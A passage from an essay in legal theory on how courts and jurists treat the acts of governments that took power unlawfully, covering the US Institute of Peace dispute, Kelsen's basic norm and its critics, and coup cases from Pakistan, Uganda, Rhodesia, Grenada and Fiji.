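They kept it for about five weeks. On 27 June three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington, suspended the injunction until the appeal was decided. The judges cited the Institute's work with Palestinian and Israeli representatives on Gaza, its help with ceasefire efforts in the Philippines and its office in Kabul. They considered brokering peace abroad an exercise of executive power, and so thought the government was likely to win. They also thought keeping the president from exercising this power would do more harm than keeping the board members out of office.

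The stay let the administration regain control of the Institute, and Howell's declaration no longer affected who could run it, but the stay did not decide whether the acts were void. If the government wins, the acts of March 2025 were valid when the new leadership performed them, despite the ruling in May, whereas a win for the board members would mean that the acts were void throughout, including the months when everyone had to work around them. The full D.C. Circuit declined to reconsider the stay on 24 July. On 26 November, another panel of the court refused to lift part of it, holding that the board members had not shown a relevant change in circumstances.

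If the board members won, the question would also arise whether Jackson was a de facto officer. The presidency of the Institute is a real office, so *Norton* would not prevent the doctrine from applying, and Jackson had an apparent appointment. A supplier who signed a contract with him in good faith might well be able to keep its money. But the board members challenged his authority almost immediately, so on the reasoning in *Ryder* the doctrine should not be a defence against them.

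The board members' chances have fallen since then. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided the case of Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. *Supreme Court upholds Trump's firings of the heads of independent federal agencies* (Viviani, 2026) reports that the court upheld the dismissals but made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* describes the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The board members can still argue that the Institute is not such an agency, but Howell's finding that it belongs to the federal government makes this harder. In November the D.C. Circuit was still working out how far the ruling reaches. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that a panel considered the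 removal of members from two little-known government boards.

The administration has changed the building as well as the leadership. Price and Fields (2025) reported in *Trump added his name to the U.S. Institute of Peace building* that by December 2025 it had renamed the Institute after Trump and put his name on the headquarters while the litigation continued. Fayaz (2026) reported in *Another DC institution battles Trump over putting his name on building* that the challengers asked the court the following September to stop the administration from carving the name into the building. The court blocked the carving on 30 September 2026. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Court Blocked the Carving* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage, found that the order left the stay in place and the administration in control. The letters added in December are bolted on, so a court that ruled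 for the board members could still have them taken down.

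## Kelsen's account of revolution and its critics

Both sides in the Institute of Peace case accept the US Constitution and argue about what it permits. Revolutionaries, by contrast, reject the constitution that makes their acts void. If they win, judges and officials have to decide which constitution they now serve. Hans Kelsen, who helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution, wanted to explain how lawyers come to treat the acts of successful revolutionaries as law. His explanation depends on what he called the basic norm. Duxbury (2007), in *The Basic Norm*, finds the idea unchanged in principle between the 1934 and 1960 editions of Kelsen's *Pure Theory of Law*.

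### The chain of validity

For Kelsen, a norm is valid if people ought to behave as it prescribes, and no fact can establish that by itself. A bandit can force a traveller to hand over money, but Kelsen wrote in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) that the bandit's command is not binding. A command binds only if a norm authorises the person who gives it, and that norm depends on a higher one.

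Kelsen, in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, an extract from the second edition of *Pure Theory of Law*, asks why hanging a prisoner can be a lawful execution and not a murder. The answer has several steps:

1. A court sentenced the prisoner to death.
2. A criminal statute authorised the sentence.
3. The constitution authorised the legislature to pass the statute.
4. An earlier constitution may have authorised the present one, for instance through its amendment procedure.

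If we trace a law's authority back far enough, we reach a constitution that nobody had legal authority to make. Its makers either broke an older constitution or founded a state where there had been none. Green (2005), in *Legal Revolutions*, traces an American example. A rule requiring lawyers to report securities violations depends on a 2002 statute, which depends on Congress's constitutional power over commerce. The Constitution depends on its own Article VII, which let conventions in nine of the thirteen states bring it into force. The Articles of Confederation, then in effect, required Congress and every state legislature to agree to any change, and no law authorised anyone to make Article VII.

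Kelsen argued that lawyers presuppose that people ought to behave as the first constitution prescribes. He called this presupposition the basic norm. Nobody enacted it, but a lawyer has to assume it to treat the people who wrote the first constitution as lawmakers. Kelsen thought that lawyers mostly do this without noticing.

### Revolution and the principle of effectiveness

Ordinarily a norm stays valid until it expires or is ended in a way the legal order provides, such as repeal. Kelsen called this the principle of legitimacy. King and colleagues' model follows it without exception, so in their model a general's decrees would still be void after fifty years of obedience. Kelsen thought no lawyer would call such decrees void in an actual country.

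Kelsen defined a revolution as any change or replacement of a constitution by means that the constitution did not provide for. A mass movement, a few officers or the government itself can carry it out, with or without force. The definition therefore includes coups. It can also include changes that disturb hardly anyone, and Green thinks the adoption of the US Constitution was probably a revolution only in this legal sense.

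Conversely, a political upheaval may not be a revolution in Kelsen's sense. Schilling, in *Alec Stone Sweet's “Juridical Coup d’État” Revisited* (2012), argues that Hitler's takeover was not one, because the Weimar constitution and the Enabling Act passed under it remained the formal basis of German law. This assumes that the Reichstag passed the Act properly, even though arrests had kept the Communist deputies away.

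In Kelsen's main example, a group tries to overthrow a monarchy by force and set up a republic. The legal result depends on whether people then behave, by and large, as the new order requires.

| | If the republic's order becomes effective | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The proclamation of the republic | The first constitution of a new legal order | Part of the crime of treason |
| The people who proclaimed it | A government with authority to make law | Defendants under the monarchy's criminal law |
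| The monarch's later decrees | Without legal authority | Valid law |
| What lawyers presuppose | People ought to follow the republican constitution | People ought to follow the monarchical constitution |

The conspirators may have done the same things in both cases. Jones and Sergot's logic does not determine which legal order is in force, but Kelsen supplies a test. Lawyers presuppose the basic norm of whichever constitution is effective, meaning that, in general, people obey the norms made under it and officials apply them. He called this the principle of effectiveness, and it limits the principle of legitimacy.

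Kelsen insisted that obedience is a condition of the law's validity and not the reason for it. He set out the argument as a syllogism, which in slightly simplified form reads:

1. People ought to behave according to the constitution that is actually established and effective.
2. This constitution is actually established and effective.
3. Therefore, people ought to behave according to the legal order based on it.

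Only the first premise contains an "ought", so only it can be the reason for the "ought" in the conclusion. The second premise states a fact, and when people stop obeying the old constitution, that premise is no longer true of it and the conclusion no longer follows. Kelsen compared effectiveness to food, which people need to stay alive, although being alive is not the same as being fed.

The condition applies mainly to the legal order as a whole. A thief's escape does not invalidate the law against theft, and a new statute is valid before anyone has had a chance to obey it. But Kelsen thought a single rule could also lose its validity if people permanently ignored it, a process lawyers call desuetude.

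### Why the old statutes become new law

Revolutionaries usually replace the constitution and a few politically important statutes and leave the rest of the law, such as contract law, alone. Kelsen thought these older laws had been valid only because they were made under the old constitution. Once that constitution is gone, the same text can be valid only if the new constitution adopts it, expressly or tacitly. He therefore considered it inaccurate to say that the old laws "remain" in force. He called their adoption "reception" and compared it to the German adoption of Roman law.

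In Kelsen's view, a revolution replaces the entire legal order, even if most of the statutes stay the same. Suppose the monarchy's law required two witnesses for a will, and the republic's courts still require two. A lawyer explaining why the rule was binding would have traced it to the monarch before the revolution, but would now trace it to the republic's constitution. On this view, any old statute that the new order does not adopt ceases to be law without being repealed.

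### What success does not prove

Kelsen held that law can have any content, so we cannot infer whether a decree is good from its legal validity. He did not claim that a regime's success makes it just.

Kelsen also did not claim that anyone has a moral duty to obey the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* emphasises that the basic norm is optional. An anarchist who refuses to presuppose it sees only power relations where other people see law. But Kelsen added that an anarchist who was also a law professor could describe the law accurately without approving of it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the similar example of a Catholic priest who is an expert in Jewish law and can explain what it requires without believing that he has to follow it. In the same way, a lawyer under a junta can tell a client that a decree is valid while privately hoping that the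 client breaks it.

Kelsen also did not think his theory could require a judge to accept a new government. In *When and why does the Grundnorm Change?* ("Grundnorm" is German for "basic norm"), Harris (1971) notes that Kelsen denied ever holding the "foolish opinion" that the theory binds judges as legal norms do. Judges in several countries relied on it after coups anyway, and in *Grundnorm and Constitution*, Hopton (1978) accuses those in Rhodesia of misrepresenting it to disguise a political choice.

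### Hart's rule of recognition

H. L. A. Hart thought that lawyers did not need the presupposition. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he argued that a legal system rests on a rule of recognition, a shared practice by which officials identify what counts as law. In Britain, roughly, they treat what the monarch and Parliament enact together as law. An observer can find out whether officials follow this practice, so no one needs to assume that the rule is valid. Hart compared Kelsen's claim that we assume the ultimate rule is valid to saying that we assume, but can never prove, that the standard metre bar in Paris is correct.

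Hart gave two conditions for a legal system to exist. People must generally obey its rules, and officials must accept its rule of recognition, along with its rules for changing the law and deciding disputes, as common standards for their own conduct. This is more precise than Kelsen's requirement that a legal order be "by and large" effective, which doesn't separate the obedience of citizens from the decisions of judges. If a junta's subjects obeyed out of fear while most judges and civil servants still treated the old constitution as binding, the junta would fail Hart's second condition.

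The theories also differ over a colony that becomes independent peacefully. Suppose the British Parliament gives a colony its own constitution, and the colony's courts later stop recognising Parliament's power to legislate for it. Hart gives the better answer. He holds that there are now two legal systems, because the two countries' courts use different ultimate tests. On Kelsen's account, nobody has broken a rule, and both countries' laws still trace back to the same basic norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz used orderly secession as a counterexample to Kelsen's view that laws with the same basic norm belong to the same system.

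Hart's account of nullity also helps to explain what a revolution changes. Some theorists had treated nullity as a kind of punishment. Hart replied that a rule against stealing would still be intelligible without a penalty, but there would be no rule requiring witnesses to a will if a will without them were just as good. Nullity is therefore part of any rule that sets conditions for validity. A general's decree is void while officials use a test of law that it fails, and it stops being void in their courts when they adopt a test that it passes.

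### When officials disagree

Hart discussed several ways in which a legal system can break down, including rebellion, foreign occupation and a collapse into banditry. He pointed out that a rebellion might only put unauthorised people into existing offices without creating a new legal system. He also declined to say exactly when an old system ends. Its courts may keep applying its law, perhaps in exile, after people in the territory have stopped obeying it. He thought that while there is a real chance of restoration, it would be wrong to say flatly that the system no longer exists.

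A restored government may enact that its law was in force throughout. Its courts will then have to treat the rebels' decrees as void from the start, but the enactment can't change what people did in the meantime. Green quotes Hart's example of a British statute declaring that the law of Tsarist Russia was still the law of Russian territory. English courts would have to apply Tsarist law to cases with a Russian element, but the legal system in the Soviet Union would still be the Soviet one.

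Officials may also split among themselves. In 1952 South Africa's highest court struck down a statute that removed "Coloured" voters from the common electoral roll, because Parliament had not used the special procedure that the constitution required. Parliament then set itself up as a "High Court of Parliament" and reversed the ruling. The ordinary courts held that this new court was void as well. Hart thought if the government had persisted, South Africa would have alternated endlessly between two views of what counted as valid law. The government backed down, and a few years later enlarged the Senate to get the majority it needed.

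The English lawyer William Wade thought the practice of judges in particular was decisive. In *The Basis of Legal Sovereignty* (1955) he argued that the rule requiring courts to obey statutes can't come from a statute, because that statute would bind the courts only if the rule already existed. He called the rule an "ultimate political fact" that only a revolution could change. After the execution of Charles I in 1649, English courts enforced the laws of a Commonwealth that had no king. After the Restoration in 1660 they treated those laws as void and counted Charles II's reign from his father's death. In Wade's view the judges had transferred their allegiance both times, without authority from the constitution they were leaving.

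Wade's examples also show the limits of judicial independence in a revolution, since a new regime that can replace the existing judges does not have to persuade them. Half of the twelve common-law judges refused to serve the Commonwealth in 1649, and the new rulers appointed others.

Green cautions against using officials' acceptance of an authority to justify the law. That acceptance can explain why lawyers stop their inquiry at a certain authority. But if it were also the officials' legal reason for obeying that authority, the officials would be the real sovereign. Before 1789, French officials obeyed Louis XVI because he was king. If they had obeyed him only because officials in general had agreed to, there would have been no legal revolution when the National Assembly replaced him, because the same sovereign would only have changed its delegate.

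Green's account of that summer illustrates how hard it can be to date such a change. In June 1789, even many members of the Assembly thought that a new constitution would need the king's approval. Green argues that by August, after the storming of the Bastille, the Assembly's authority no longer depended on the king. He still accepted the Declaration of the Rights of Man, but in Green's view he was only acknowledging what was already law.

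### Harris on the meanings of validity

Harris's main objection to Kelsen's argument is that it shifts between different senses of "valid", especially when Kelsen moves from a norm's place in the legal order to its effectiveness. Calling a junta's curfew valid, for example, might mean that the junta's constitution authorises it, that people comply with it, that a lawyer can include it in a consistent description of the country's law, or that people morally ought to obey it.

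The slide matters for the syllogism because, if the "ought" in the conclusion is moral, the argument gives successful usurpers a moral claim to obedience, which Kelsen denied they had. The argument is much easier to defend if "ought" means only that a lawyer can describe the curfew as part of a consistent legal order. Harris thinks Hart's criticism does not apply to Kelsen if Kelsen meant validity in this weaker sense.

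This reading also suggests answers to the two questions in Harris's title. The basic norm changes when a different constitution becomes effective, and it changes because lawyers want to describe the law that people are actually following. The drawback is that the basic norm becomes a tool for description and is not claimed to be true. Harris points out that observation could neither prove nor disprove it, and that it would be useless if somebody found a better account of how lawyers reason. In 1966 Kelsen himself called it a fiction, because it treats the law as resting on an act of will that nobody performed.

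### Finnis on continuity

John Finnis objected to Kelsen's claim that a revolution replaces the whole legal order. According to Green, Finnis's 1973 essay *Revolutions and Continuity of Law* finds Kelsen's definition of revolution arbitrary and ambiguous. The criticism is understandable because de Gaulle's irregular amendment of 1962 looks like a revolution on Kelsen's definition, so every French law on marriage, tax and road traffic would have acquired a new basis that autumn.

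Finnis (2011), in *Philosophy of Law*, distinguishes two things that people call a legal system: a set of rules, and the society that has those rules, with its people, groups and institutions. A society usually survives a coup, and Finnis thinks this helps to explain why its rules survive too. In the 1973 essay he proposed that a law validly made under the rules of its time stays valid until it expires or somebody repeals it under the rules in force at the time of repeal. A revolution can therefore change who may repeal a marriage law, for example, while leaving the law itself unchanged.

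Kelsen's defenders can reply that the two theories nearly always give the same practical result. If the new rulers say nothing about marriage, Kelsen infers that they tacitly adopted the old law, while Finnis infers that it continued. If they abolish that law, both agree that it is no longer in force. Defenders can also say that Kelsen was classifying changes by their legal form and never claimed that every revolution was a major event.

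Finnis's version is still simpler. Suppose a couple marry on the morning after a coup, before the junta has issued any rules. Finnis can simply say that they are married, while Kelsen has to say either that the old constitution was still in force that morning or that an unwritten new one had already adopted the marriage law.

Finnis and Kelsen disagree more deeply about why anyone should treat a past decision as binding today. Finnis agrees with Kelsen that a fact alone never gives a reason to obey, but he doesn't think an unexplained presupposition is enough either. He looks for reasons in what people need from law, such as stable expectations and fairness between those who have already complied and those who are now asked to. He therefore considers it incoherent for a judge to use a theory that claims to be value-free as a guide to duty after a coup. The best reply is to concede that a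 judge still deciding whether to accept the new constitution needs moral and political reasons that Kelsen's theory leaves out. The theory can still explain how a judge who has accepted the constitution will reason from it.

### How much obedience is enough

Kelsen never specified how much obedience "by and large" requires. He set only an upper and a lower limit. If people always obeyed the rules, the rules would amount to telling them to do whatever they do. If people never obeyed, there would be no legal order. Almost every real dispute falls between these limits, and the phrase doesn't specify which rules count, over how much territory or for how long. It therefore doesn't settle a case such as a junta that might collect taxes in every city but control none of the countryside at night.

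The vagueness is not a good reason to reject the theory. "Adult" and "city" have unclear boundaries too, and Hart's more detailed account also gives no exact date for the end of a legal system. The difficulty is that Kelsen's test works best once the struggle is over, but people need it most before then, when officials often have to act without knowing whether the new order is effective and their actions affect whether it will be. A police chief who waits to see whether the junta is effective is helping to decide the outcome. Harris mentions the suggestion of another lawyer, R. W. M. Dias, that Rhodesia's judges might have forced the new order to include principles of justice by holding out for them.

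### Whether might becomes right

Kelsen acknowledged that the basic norm turns power into law "in a certain sense". In a comment published in 1927, he said that anyone who looks behind the positive law will find "the Gorgon head of power". In *Pure Theory of Law*, he accepted that a band of robbers could become a state if it controlled a territory effectively enough to exclude any other legal order, and he cited the pirate states of the North African coast as examples.

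Critics therefore ask whether anything except force separates the bandit from the lawmaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that, although Kelsen denied that an "ought" can follow from an "is", what people in a country actually do fully determines which basic norm lawyers presuppose there. This makes it hard to see what the presupposition adds to the facts.

Kelsen's simplest answer is that law can't exist without power but is not the same as power. If "valid" just meant "obeyed", nobody could break a valid law. A junta that has made itself the lawful government can still act unlawfully under its own constitution, and its subjects can say so. This shows that law and force are different, but it doesn't show that the junta had any right to take power.

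Kelsen gave a more ambitious answer by appealing to international law. He held that, under a principle of international law, an authority that is actually established and generally effective is a state's legitimate government. A successful revolutionary government would then get its authority from a legal norm about effective power rather than from the power itself, and the national basic norm would no longer be merely presupposed. Edwards (2025), in *Hans Kelsen, international law and the ‘primitive’ legal order*, finds that this treatment rests on an assumption in Kelsen's work from 1920 to 1960 that legal thinking makes international law a unified system with its own basic norm.

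There are serious objections to this appeal:

- Harris argues that Kelsen's version of the effectiveness principle is highly controversial, and that only some countries subordinate their own law to international law.
- Green points out that it would make legal revolutions impossible. If British and then American law were valid in the colonies only because international law recognised whoever was effective, the ultimate source of law there would have stayed the same throughout the American Revolution.
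- It moves the presupposition up a level, as Kelsen accepted, because lawyers still have to presuppose that international law is binding.

Dyzenhaus (2026), in *The Drive towards Substance in Kelsen's Pure Theory of Law*, tries to save the appeal by giving the law more content than Kelsen allowed. He reads the basic norm as an assumption that anyone asking about the law's authority must make, and that officials must also maintain by how they act. He argues that fear can make some people comply, but that a legal order is stable in the long run only if a large proportion of its subjects can regard its use of force as legitimate. They can do so only if they remain equal before the law even when they lose political arguments. A regime that reduces a group to second-class status therefore weakens its own claim to be a legal order, even if it has firm control of the capital.

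This is the most attractive reply to the charge that might becomes right, but it gives up a good deal of Kelsen's theory. Dyzenhaus accepts that it abandons Kelsen's neutrality about values, and he relies mainly on writings from the 1920s and early 1930s, leaving out the second edition of *Pure Theory of Law*. The reply also depends on a claim about stability that history only partly supports, since Rome kept slaves under an elaborate legal system for centuries. Kelsen himself observed that weaker groups may comply with an order they do not consider legitimate because they must settle for the little protection it gives them.

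## How courts have judged governments that seized power

Kelsen wrote his account of revolution for people who describe the law, but from 1958 judges used it to decide whether prisoners should go free. The cases usually begin when someone such as a detainee, a taxpayer or a dismissed official argues that an order is void because the people who made it had no authority. The judges then have to decide whether the old constitution is still the law. *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason* (Mahmud, 1994) surveyed thirteen such cases from former British colonies and other common-law territories, and found that, with one exception, the courts upheld every regime still in power.

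### Success as the only test

On 7 October 1958 President Iskander Mirza of Pakistan abrogated the country's two-year-old constitution. He dissolved the national and provincial assemblies, declared martial law and put the army's commander, General Ayub Khan, in charge of it. Mahmud thinks the real aim was to avoid an election due the following February. Mirza then issued an order that kept most other laws in force.

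The Supreme Court ruled on the coup in *State v Dosso*, twenty days after it happened. The case combined four criminal appeals under a colonial regulation for the tribal areas. Two High Courts had found that the regulation violated the constitution's guarantees of due process and equal protection, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether their orders remained valid now that the constitution was no longer in force. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir, relying on Kelsen, held that a revolution becomes lawful if the people who take power can make the inhabitants conform to the new regime. He found that Mirza had done so, which made Mirza's order the new basis of the law. Since that order contained no fundamental rights, the High Courts' orders lapsed.

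In *Dosso*, Munir cited no evidence that the coup had succeeded. Ayub Khan forced Mirza out almost at once, and the Supreme Court later complained that Munir had declared a regime effective the day before it was overthrown. It also pointed out that he had been involved in drafting the order he was ruling on.

Uganda's High Court followed *Dosso* in 1966. That February, cabinet members had called for an investigation into corruption charges against the prime minister, Milton Obote, and an army officer, Idi Amin. Obote responded by suspending parliament and the constitution with the army's support. Kirkby's *Inventing Necessity* describes how members of parliament found copies of a new constitution in their pigeonholes on 15 April. Soldiers surrounded the debate, the opposition walked out, and the remaining members voted 55 to 4 to pass the constitution, which made Obote executive president.

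Michael Matovu, a county chief whom the government had detained under emergency rules, asked the court to release him because the old constitution and its rights still applied. The government replied that making a constitution is a political act, which judges can't review, and that these judges had in any case sworn an oath to the new one. The court rejected both arguments. The oath referred to the constitution "as by law established", so the judges thought they had a duty to check that it was. They then applied four conditions:

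- there had been an abrupt political change;
- the old constitution had not provided for it;
- it had destroyed the old legal order, apart from anything the new rulers chose to keep;
- the new constitution and government were effective.

The judges had more evidence than Munir had, but most of it was affidavits from officials who worked for Obote. Nobody contradicted the affidavits, and Matovu lost. Obote stayed in power until January 1971, when Amin overthrew him.

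### Necessity and the Rhodesian judges

Judges could also use an older doctrine, state necessity, to uphold an unlawful act without changing the constitution. In 1955 Pakistan's highest court held that the constitutional acts its constituent assembly had passed since independence were void, because the governor-general had never assented to them. This removed a large part of the legal system (Peftinas, 2025, *Unconstitutional Legality*). To prevent chaos, the court let the governor-general validate the acts retrospectively. But only a lawful ruler could take such steps, only where the state's survival immediately required them, and only until a proper legislature could take over.

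In Rhodesia, judges extended the doctrine to usurpers. Ian Smith's white-minority government declared the colony independent on 11 November 1965, because Britain would not grant independence without progress towards majority rule. Britain declared the move illegal and took back the power to make Rhodesia's laws, but its governor told the judges to stay at work, and Smith wanted them to stay too. Daniel Madzimbamuto, a political activist, was already in detention. When his detention order ran out, the regime renewed it under its new constitution, and his wife Stella challenged the detention in court.

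The judges in the case gave almost every possible answer. The table includes *R v Ndhlovu*, a later case in which the Rhodesian judges replied to the Privy Council in London, which was then the final court of appeal for British colonies.

| Judges | Status of Smith's government | Which of its acts were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodesian High Court, 1966 | Unlawful | Those needed for order, if a lawful government could have done the same under the old constitution |
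| Beadle and Jarvis, on appeal, January 1968 | In de facto control but not yet lawful | Anything the previous government could have done under the old constitution |
| Quenet and Macdonald, on appeal | Lawful within Rhodesia | Anything the new constitution allowed |
| Fieldsend, on appeal | Neither lawful nor in full de facto control | Only necessary acts that respected citizens' rights |
| Privy Council majority, July 1968 | Unlawful | None |
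| Lord Pearce, dissenting in the Privy Council | Unlawful | Only necessary acts that respected citizens' rights and did not help the usurpation |
| Rhodesian appeal judges in *Ndhlovu*, September 1968 | Lawful | Anything the new constitution allowed |

Chief Justice Beadle drew a fine distinction between a regime that "seems" likely to stay in control, which he considered a de facto government, and one that "is" likely to stay, which he considered a lawful government. In January he put Smith's government in the first group. The appeal judges also found that the detention regulation went further than the emergency powers statute allowed, but the regime issued new detention orders.

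Lord Reid, for the Privy Council majority, distinguished *Dosso* and *Matovu* without rejecting their results. Nobody was still contending for power in Pakistan or Uganda, he reasoned, whereas Britain was trying to regain control of Rhodesia. He also saw no need for the doctrine of necessity, since the British government could make whatever laws Rhodesia required, but in practice nobody in Rhodesia would have enforced them. Lord Pearce, dissenting, was more realistic about this, and later judges found his opinion more useful.

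The regime had already stated in affidavits that it would ignore any ruling against it from London. In *Ndhlovu* the Rhodesian judges declared that the Privy Council's decision did not bind them. They now predicted that sanctions would fail, and so held that Smith's government had become lawful. Two judges had resigned that year, and one of them, Fieldsend, became the first chief justice of independent Zimbabwe.

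### Pakistan overrules itself

Ayub Khan governed Pakistan until March 1969, when protests forced him to hand power to General Yahya Khan, who abrogated the constitution again. Yahya's refusal to accept the result of the 1970 election led to civil war and the loss of East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Yahya lost power in December 1971. The next year, in *Asma Jilani v Government of the Punjab*, a case about detention under martial law, the Supreme Court held that Yahya had been a usurper and overruled *Dosso*.

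The judges thought Munir had misread Kelsen by treating a description of how jurists think about law as a rule for courts to apply. They also took effectiveness to mean that citizens habitually obey, which a successful seizure of power cannot show by itself.

Declaring everything Yahya had done void would have caused trouble, because the new civilian government owed its position to an election held under his rules. The court therefore "condoned" four kinds of act: completed transactions, acts the old constitution would have allowed, acts that promoted the good of the people, and those needed for the ordinary running of the state. It refused to condone anything meant to entrench the usurper. One judge, Yaqub Ali, wrote that a usurper might silence the courts for a time but should stand trial for treason as soon as he lost control of the state's forces.

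Yahya had already lost power, which made the ruling much safer to give. A harder test came in July 1977, when General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. By then a new constitution had made it treason to subvert the constitution, so Zia announced that he had only put parts of it "in abeyance". Yaqub Ali, now chief justice, agreed to hear a petition from Bhutto's wife, and Zia removed him within two days.

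The remaining judges refused to go back to *Dosso*. They held that necessity justified the coup and allowed Zia to amend the constitution, relying mainly on a speech he had made on the day of the coup. Mahmud blames the category of acts that promote "the good of the people", since *Asma Jilani* did not explain how to identify such acts or who should decide. Zia's martial law lasted more than eight years. In 1981 he demanded a new oath from the senior judges, and nineteen of them lost their posts, including the chief justice who had written the 1977 judgment.

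### Popular acceptance in Grenada and Fiji

In March 1979 a left-wing party led by Maurice Bishop overthrew the elected but notoriously corrupt government of Grenada. The new government suspended the constitution and replaced the island's regional court with its own courts. Bishop and several ministers died in October 1983 when a rival faction seized power, and an American-led invasion removed that faction within days. The state then charged nineteen people with murder, including some who had served in Bishop's government. They argued in *Mitchell v Director of Public Prosecutions* that the High Court could not try them because Bishop's government had created it unlawfully.

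In the Court of Appeal, Justice Haynes set four conditions for a revolutionary government to become lawful. It must be firmly established, with no rival. People must generally obey it, and they must do so because they support it rather than out of fear. It must also not appear oppressive or undemocratic. He did not want to encourage ambitious officers to think that a few years in power would make them legitimate.

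Haynes found that Bishop's government met the first two conditions. He had too little evidence of popular support, partly because neither side had argued the point, and he asked why a popular government had waited so long to hold an election. He therefore did not find that the government had become lawful, even after more than four years in power. But the country needed a criminal court, so he upheld the existing one temporarily on grounds of necessity. The trial went ahead and ended in December 1986 with fourteen death sentences, which the government later commuted. The temporary court lasted until Grenada rejoined the regional court in 1991.

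Liverpool, another judge in *Mitchell*, thought the same government had become lawful because people obeyed it and paid their taxes without resistance. Popular support is hard to measure where nobody can vote against the government. In 1988 the High Court of Lesotho acknowledged that people may submit to a regime out of weakness or fear, but still counted such submission as acceptance. This makes the test of popular support hardly different from the test of effectiveness.

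Fiji's Court of Appeal tried to make the test stricter. In May 2000 armed rebels stormed parliament and took the prime minister and other politicians hostage. The army's commander, Frank Bainimarama, took executive power, announced that he had abrogated the 1997 constitution, and installed a civilian interim government. Chandrika Prasad, a farmer of Indian descent who had lost his property in the unrest, asked the courts to declare the constitution still in force.

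He won in the High Court and again on appeal in March 2001. The Court of Appeal required the government to prove, to a high standard, that it was firmly in control with the people's agreement. Tax and land officials had worked normally throughout the coup, but the judges thought this proved little, since those officials needed no instructions from ministers. The court also counted the ousted government as a rival because it was willing to return, even though it had no soldiers. The regime had held no elections, which would have been powerful evidence in its favor.

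*Prasad* is unusual because the government was still in office when it lost the case. The government accepted that the constitution remained in force, but the president called a new election instead of restoring the ousted prime minister, and the interim leader won. Bainimarama took power for himself in December 2006. The Court of Appeal held that takeover unlawful on 9 April 2009. The next day, the president abrogated the constitution and dismissed all the judges. In 2013 the unelected government issued a new constitution by decree.

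In 2025 an elected cabinet asked the Supreme Court of Fiji how that constitution could be amended. In *Miscellaneous Case No 1 of 2025* (2025), the court first had to decide whether it was Fiji's constitution at all. The judges considered how long it had operated, whether people obeyed it and had arranged their affairs around it, whether there had been elections, and whether rejecting it would cause disorder. They also considered how well it protected rights and whether the people could change it. They called broad acceptance, "or at least acquiescence", a key factor.

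Fiji's Supreme Court recognised the regime's constitution but rejected its amendment thresholds, which would have made the document almost permanent. International IDEA's *Supreme Court ruling lowers constitutional amendment standards* (2025) reports that an amendment had needed three-quarters of parliament and then three-quarters of all eligible voters. The judges required only two-thirds of parliament before a referendum. Courts in the earlier cases had mostly accepted or rejected a regime's constitution as a whole.

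### The same coup under three tests

Courts have applied three tests. Under the first, effectiveness, a regime is lawful once it has firm control. The second also requires popular acceptance. The third, necessity, validates particular acts but leaves the regime unlawful.

Suppose a colonel overthrows an elected government. Eighteen months later his officers run every ministry, people obey his decrees, and no foreign state or armed group is trying to remove him. But he has banned protests and held no elections, and the ousted prime minister says she is ready to return. The table applies the strict version of necessity that Lord Pearce proposed.

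| Question for the court | Effectiveness | Effectiveness and acceptance | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the colonel's government lawful? | Yes | No, because nothing shows that people freely support it | No |
| Is his tax to pay hospital staff valid? | Yes | No | Yes, if the hospitals could not otherwise stay open |
| May he detain his critics without trial? | Yes, if his own constitution allows it | No | No, because it violates their constitutional rights |
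| May he cancel elections for ten years? | Yes, if his own constitution allows it | No | No, because it entrenches him |
| Does winning a free election make him lawful? | He was lawful already | Yes, in all likelihood | The test does not cover this |

Applied on its own, the acceptance test voids the hospital tax as well as the detentions, so it is hardest on people who depend on ordinary public services. Haynes therefore combined it with necessity. The de facto officer doctrine might also protect people who dealt with the colonel's officials in good faith, but it would be difficult to apply when everyone knew about the coup.

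The doctrine of necessity produces the most sensible results in the first year or two of a regime. If the regime lasted fifty years, judges would still be excusing its decrees one at a time under a constitution that few people remembered. The doctrine's strictness also depends on the judges who apply it, and Zia's judges could have approved every act in the table.

When courts judge a government by its effectiveness, the result depends heavily on the date of the hearing. The court in *Dosso* recognised the new regime after twenty days, while the Privy Council was still unwilling to recognise Smith's after more than two and a half years. If the prime minister had escaped abroad and was organising her return, a court following the Privy Council might refuse to recognise the colonel even though he controlled every ministry.

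### Which government the judges serve

Judges are appointed under one of the rival legal orders, so when they rule on which order is in force, they also choose which one to serve. Fieldsend thought that a court set up under the old constitution had no right to declare that it was no longer in force. The court was not, he wrote, "a creature of Frankenstein which once created can turn and destroy its maker". Beadle replied, in effect, that a constitution on paper can't enforce a judgment. In his view, the court's authority came from the government that allowed it to sit and told officials to carry out its orders. Beadle's account is more accurate about who was enforcing the judgments, but it would oblige judges to follow anyone who could stop officials from enforcing them.

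Chief Justice Roger Taney had described the problem in *Luther v Borden*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1849. In 1842 Rhode Island still operated under a royal charter of 1663 that kept most men without land from voting. Reformers held their own convention, wrote a constitution and elected Thomas Dorr governor. The charter government declared martial law, and its militia broke into the house of Martin Luther, one of Dorr's supporters, to arrest him. Martin Luther sued one of the militiamen, Luther Borden, for trespass, arguing that the people had replaced the charter government, so its soldiers had no authority to enter.

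Taney pointed out that if a state court found that another government had displaced its own, it would cease to be a court and could not rule on the question. A state court that decided the case would therefore have to affirm the government that appointed it. He held that the federal courts should not decide the question either. The US Constitution left it to Congress to recognise a state's government, and Congress had authorised the president to act when a state asked for help against an insurrection. President John Tyler had sided with the charter government. Borden won, so the law the militia relied on stayed in place even though the Court had declined to answer the constitutional question.

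The Fijian judges faced a similar difficulty in 2025. Their power to give an opinion came from the 2013 constitution, so rejecting it would have left them without that power. They based their opinion on the common law, which was independent of both constitutions and had applied in Fiji continuously since it became a British colony in 1874. In their view, the common law contained a rule for recognising constitutions, and their judicial oath to uphold the laws of Fiji included that rule. This is a better answer than Beadle's because it lets judges refuse to recognise a regime that pays their salaries. But judges make the common law, so they would still be choosing a constitution under a rule they had developed themselves.

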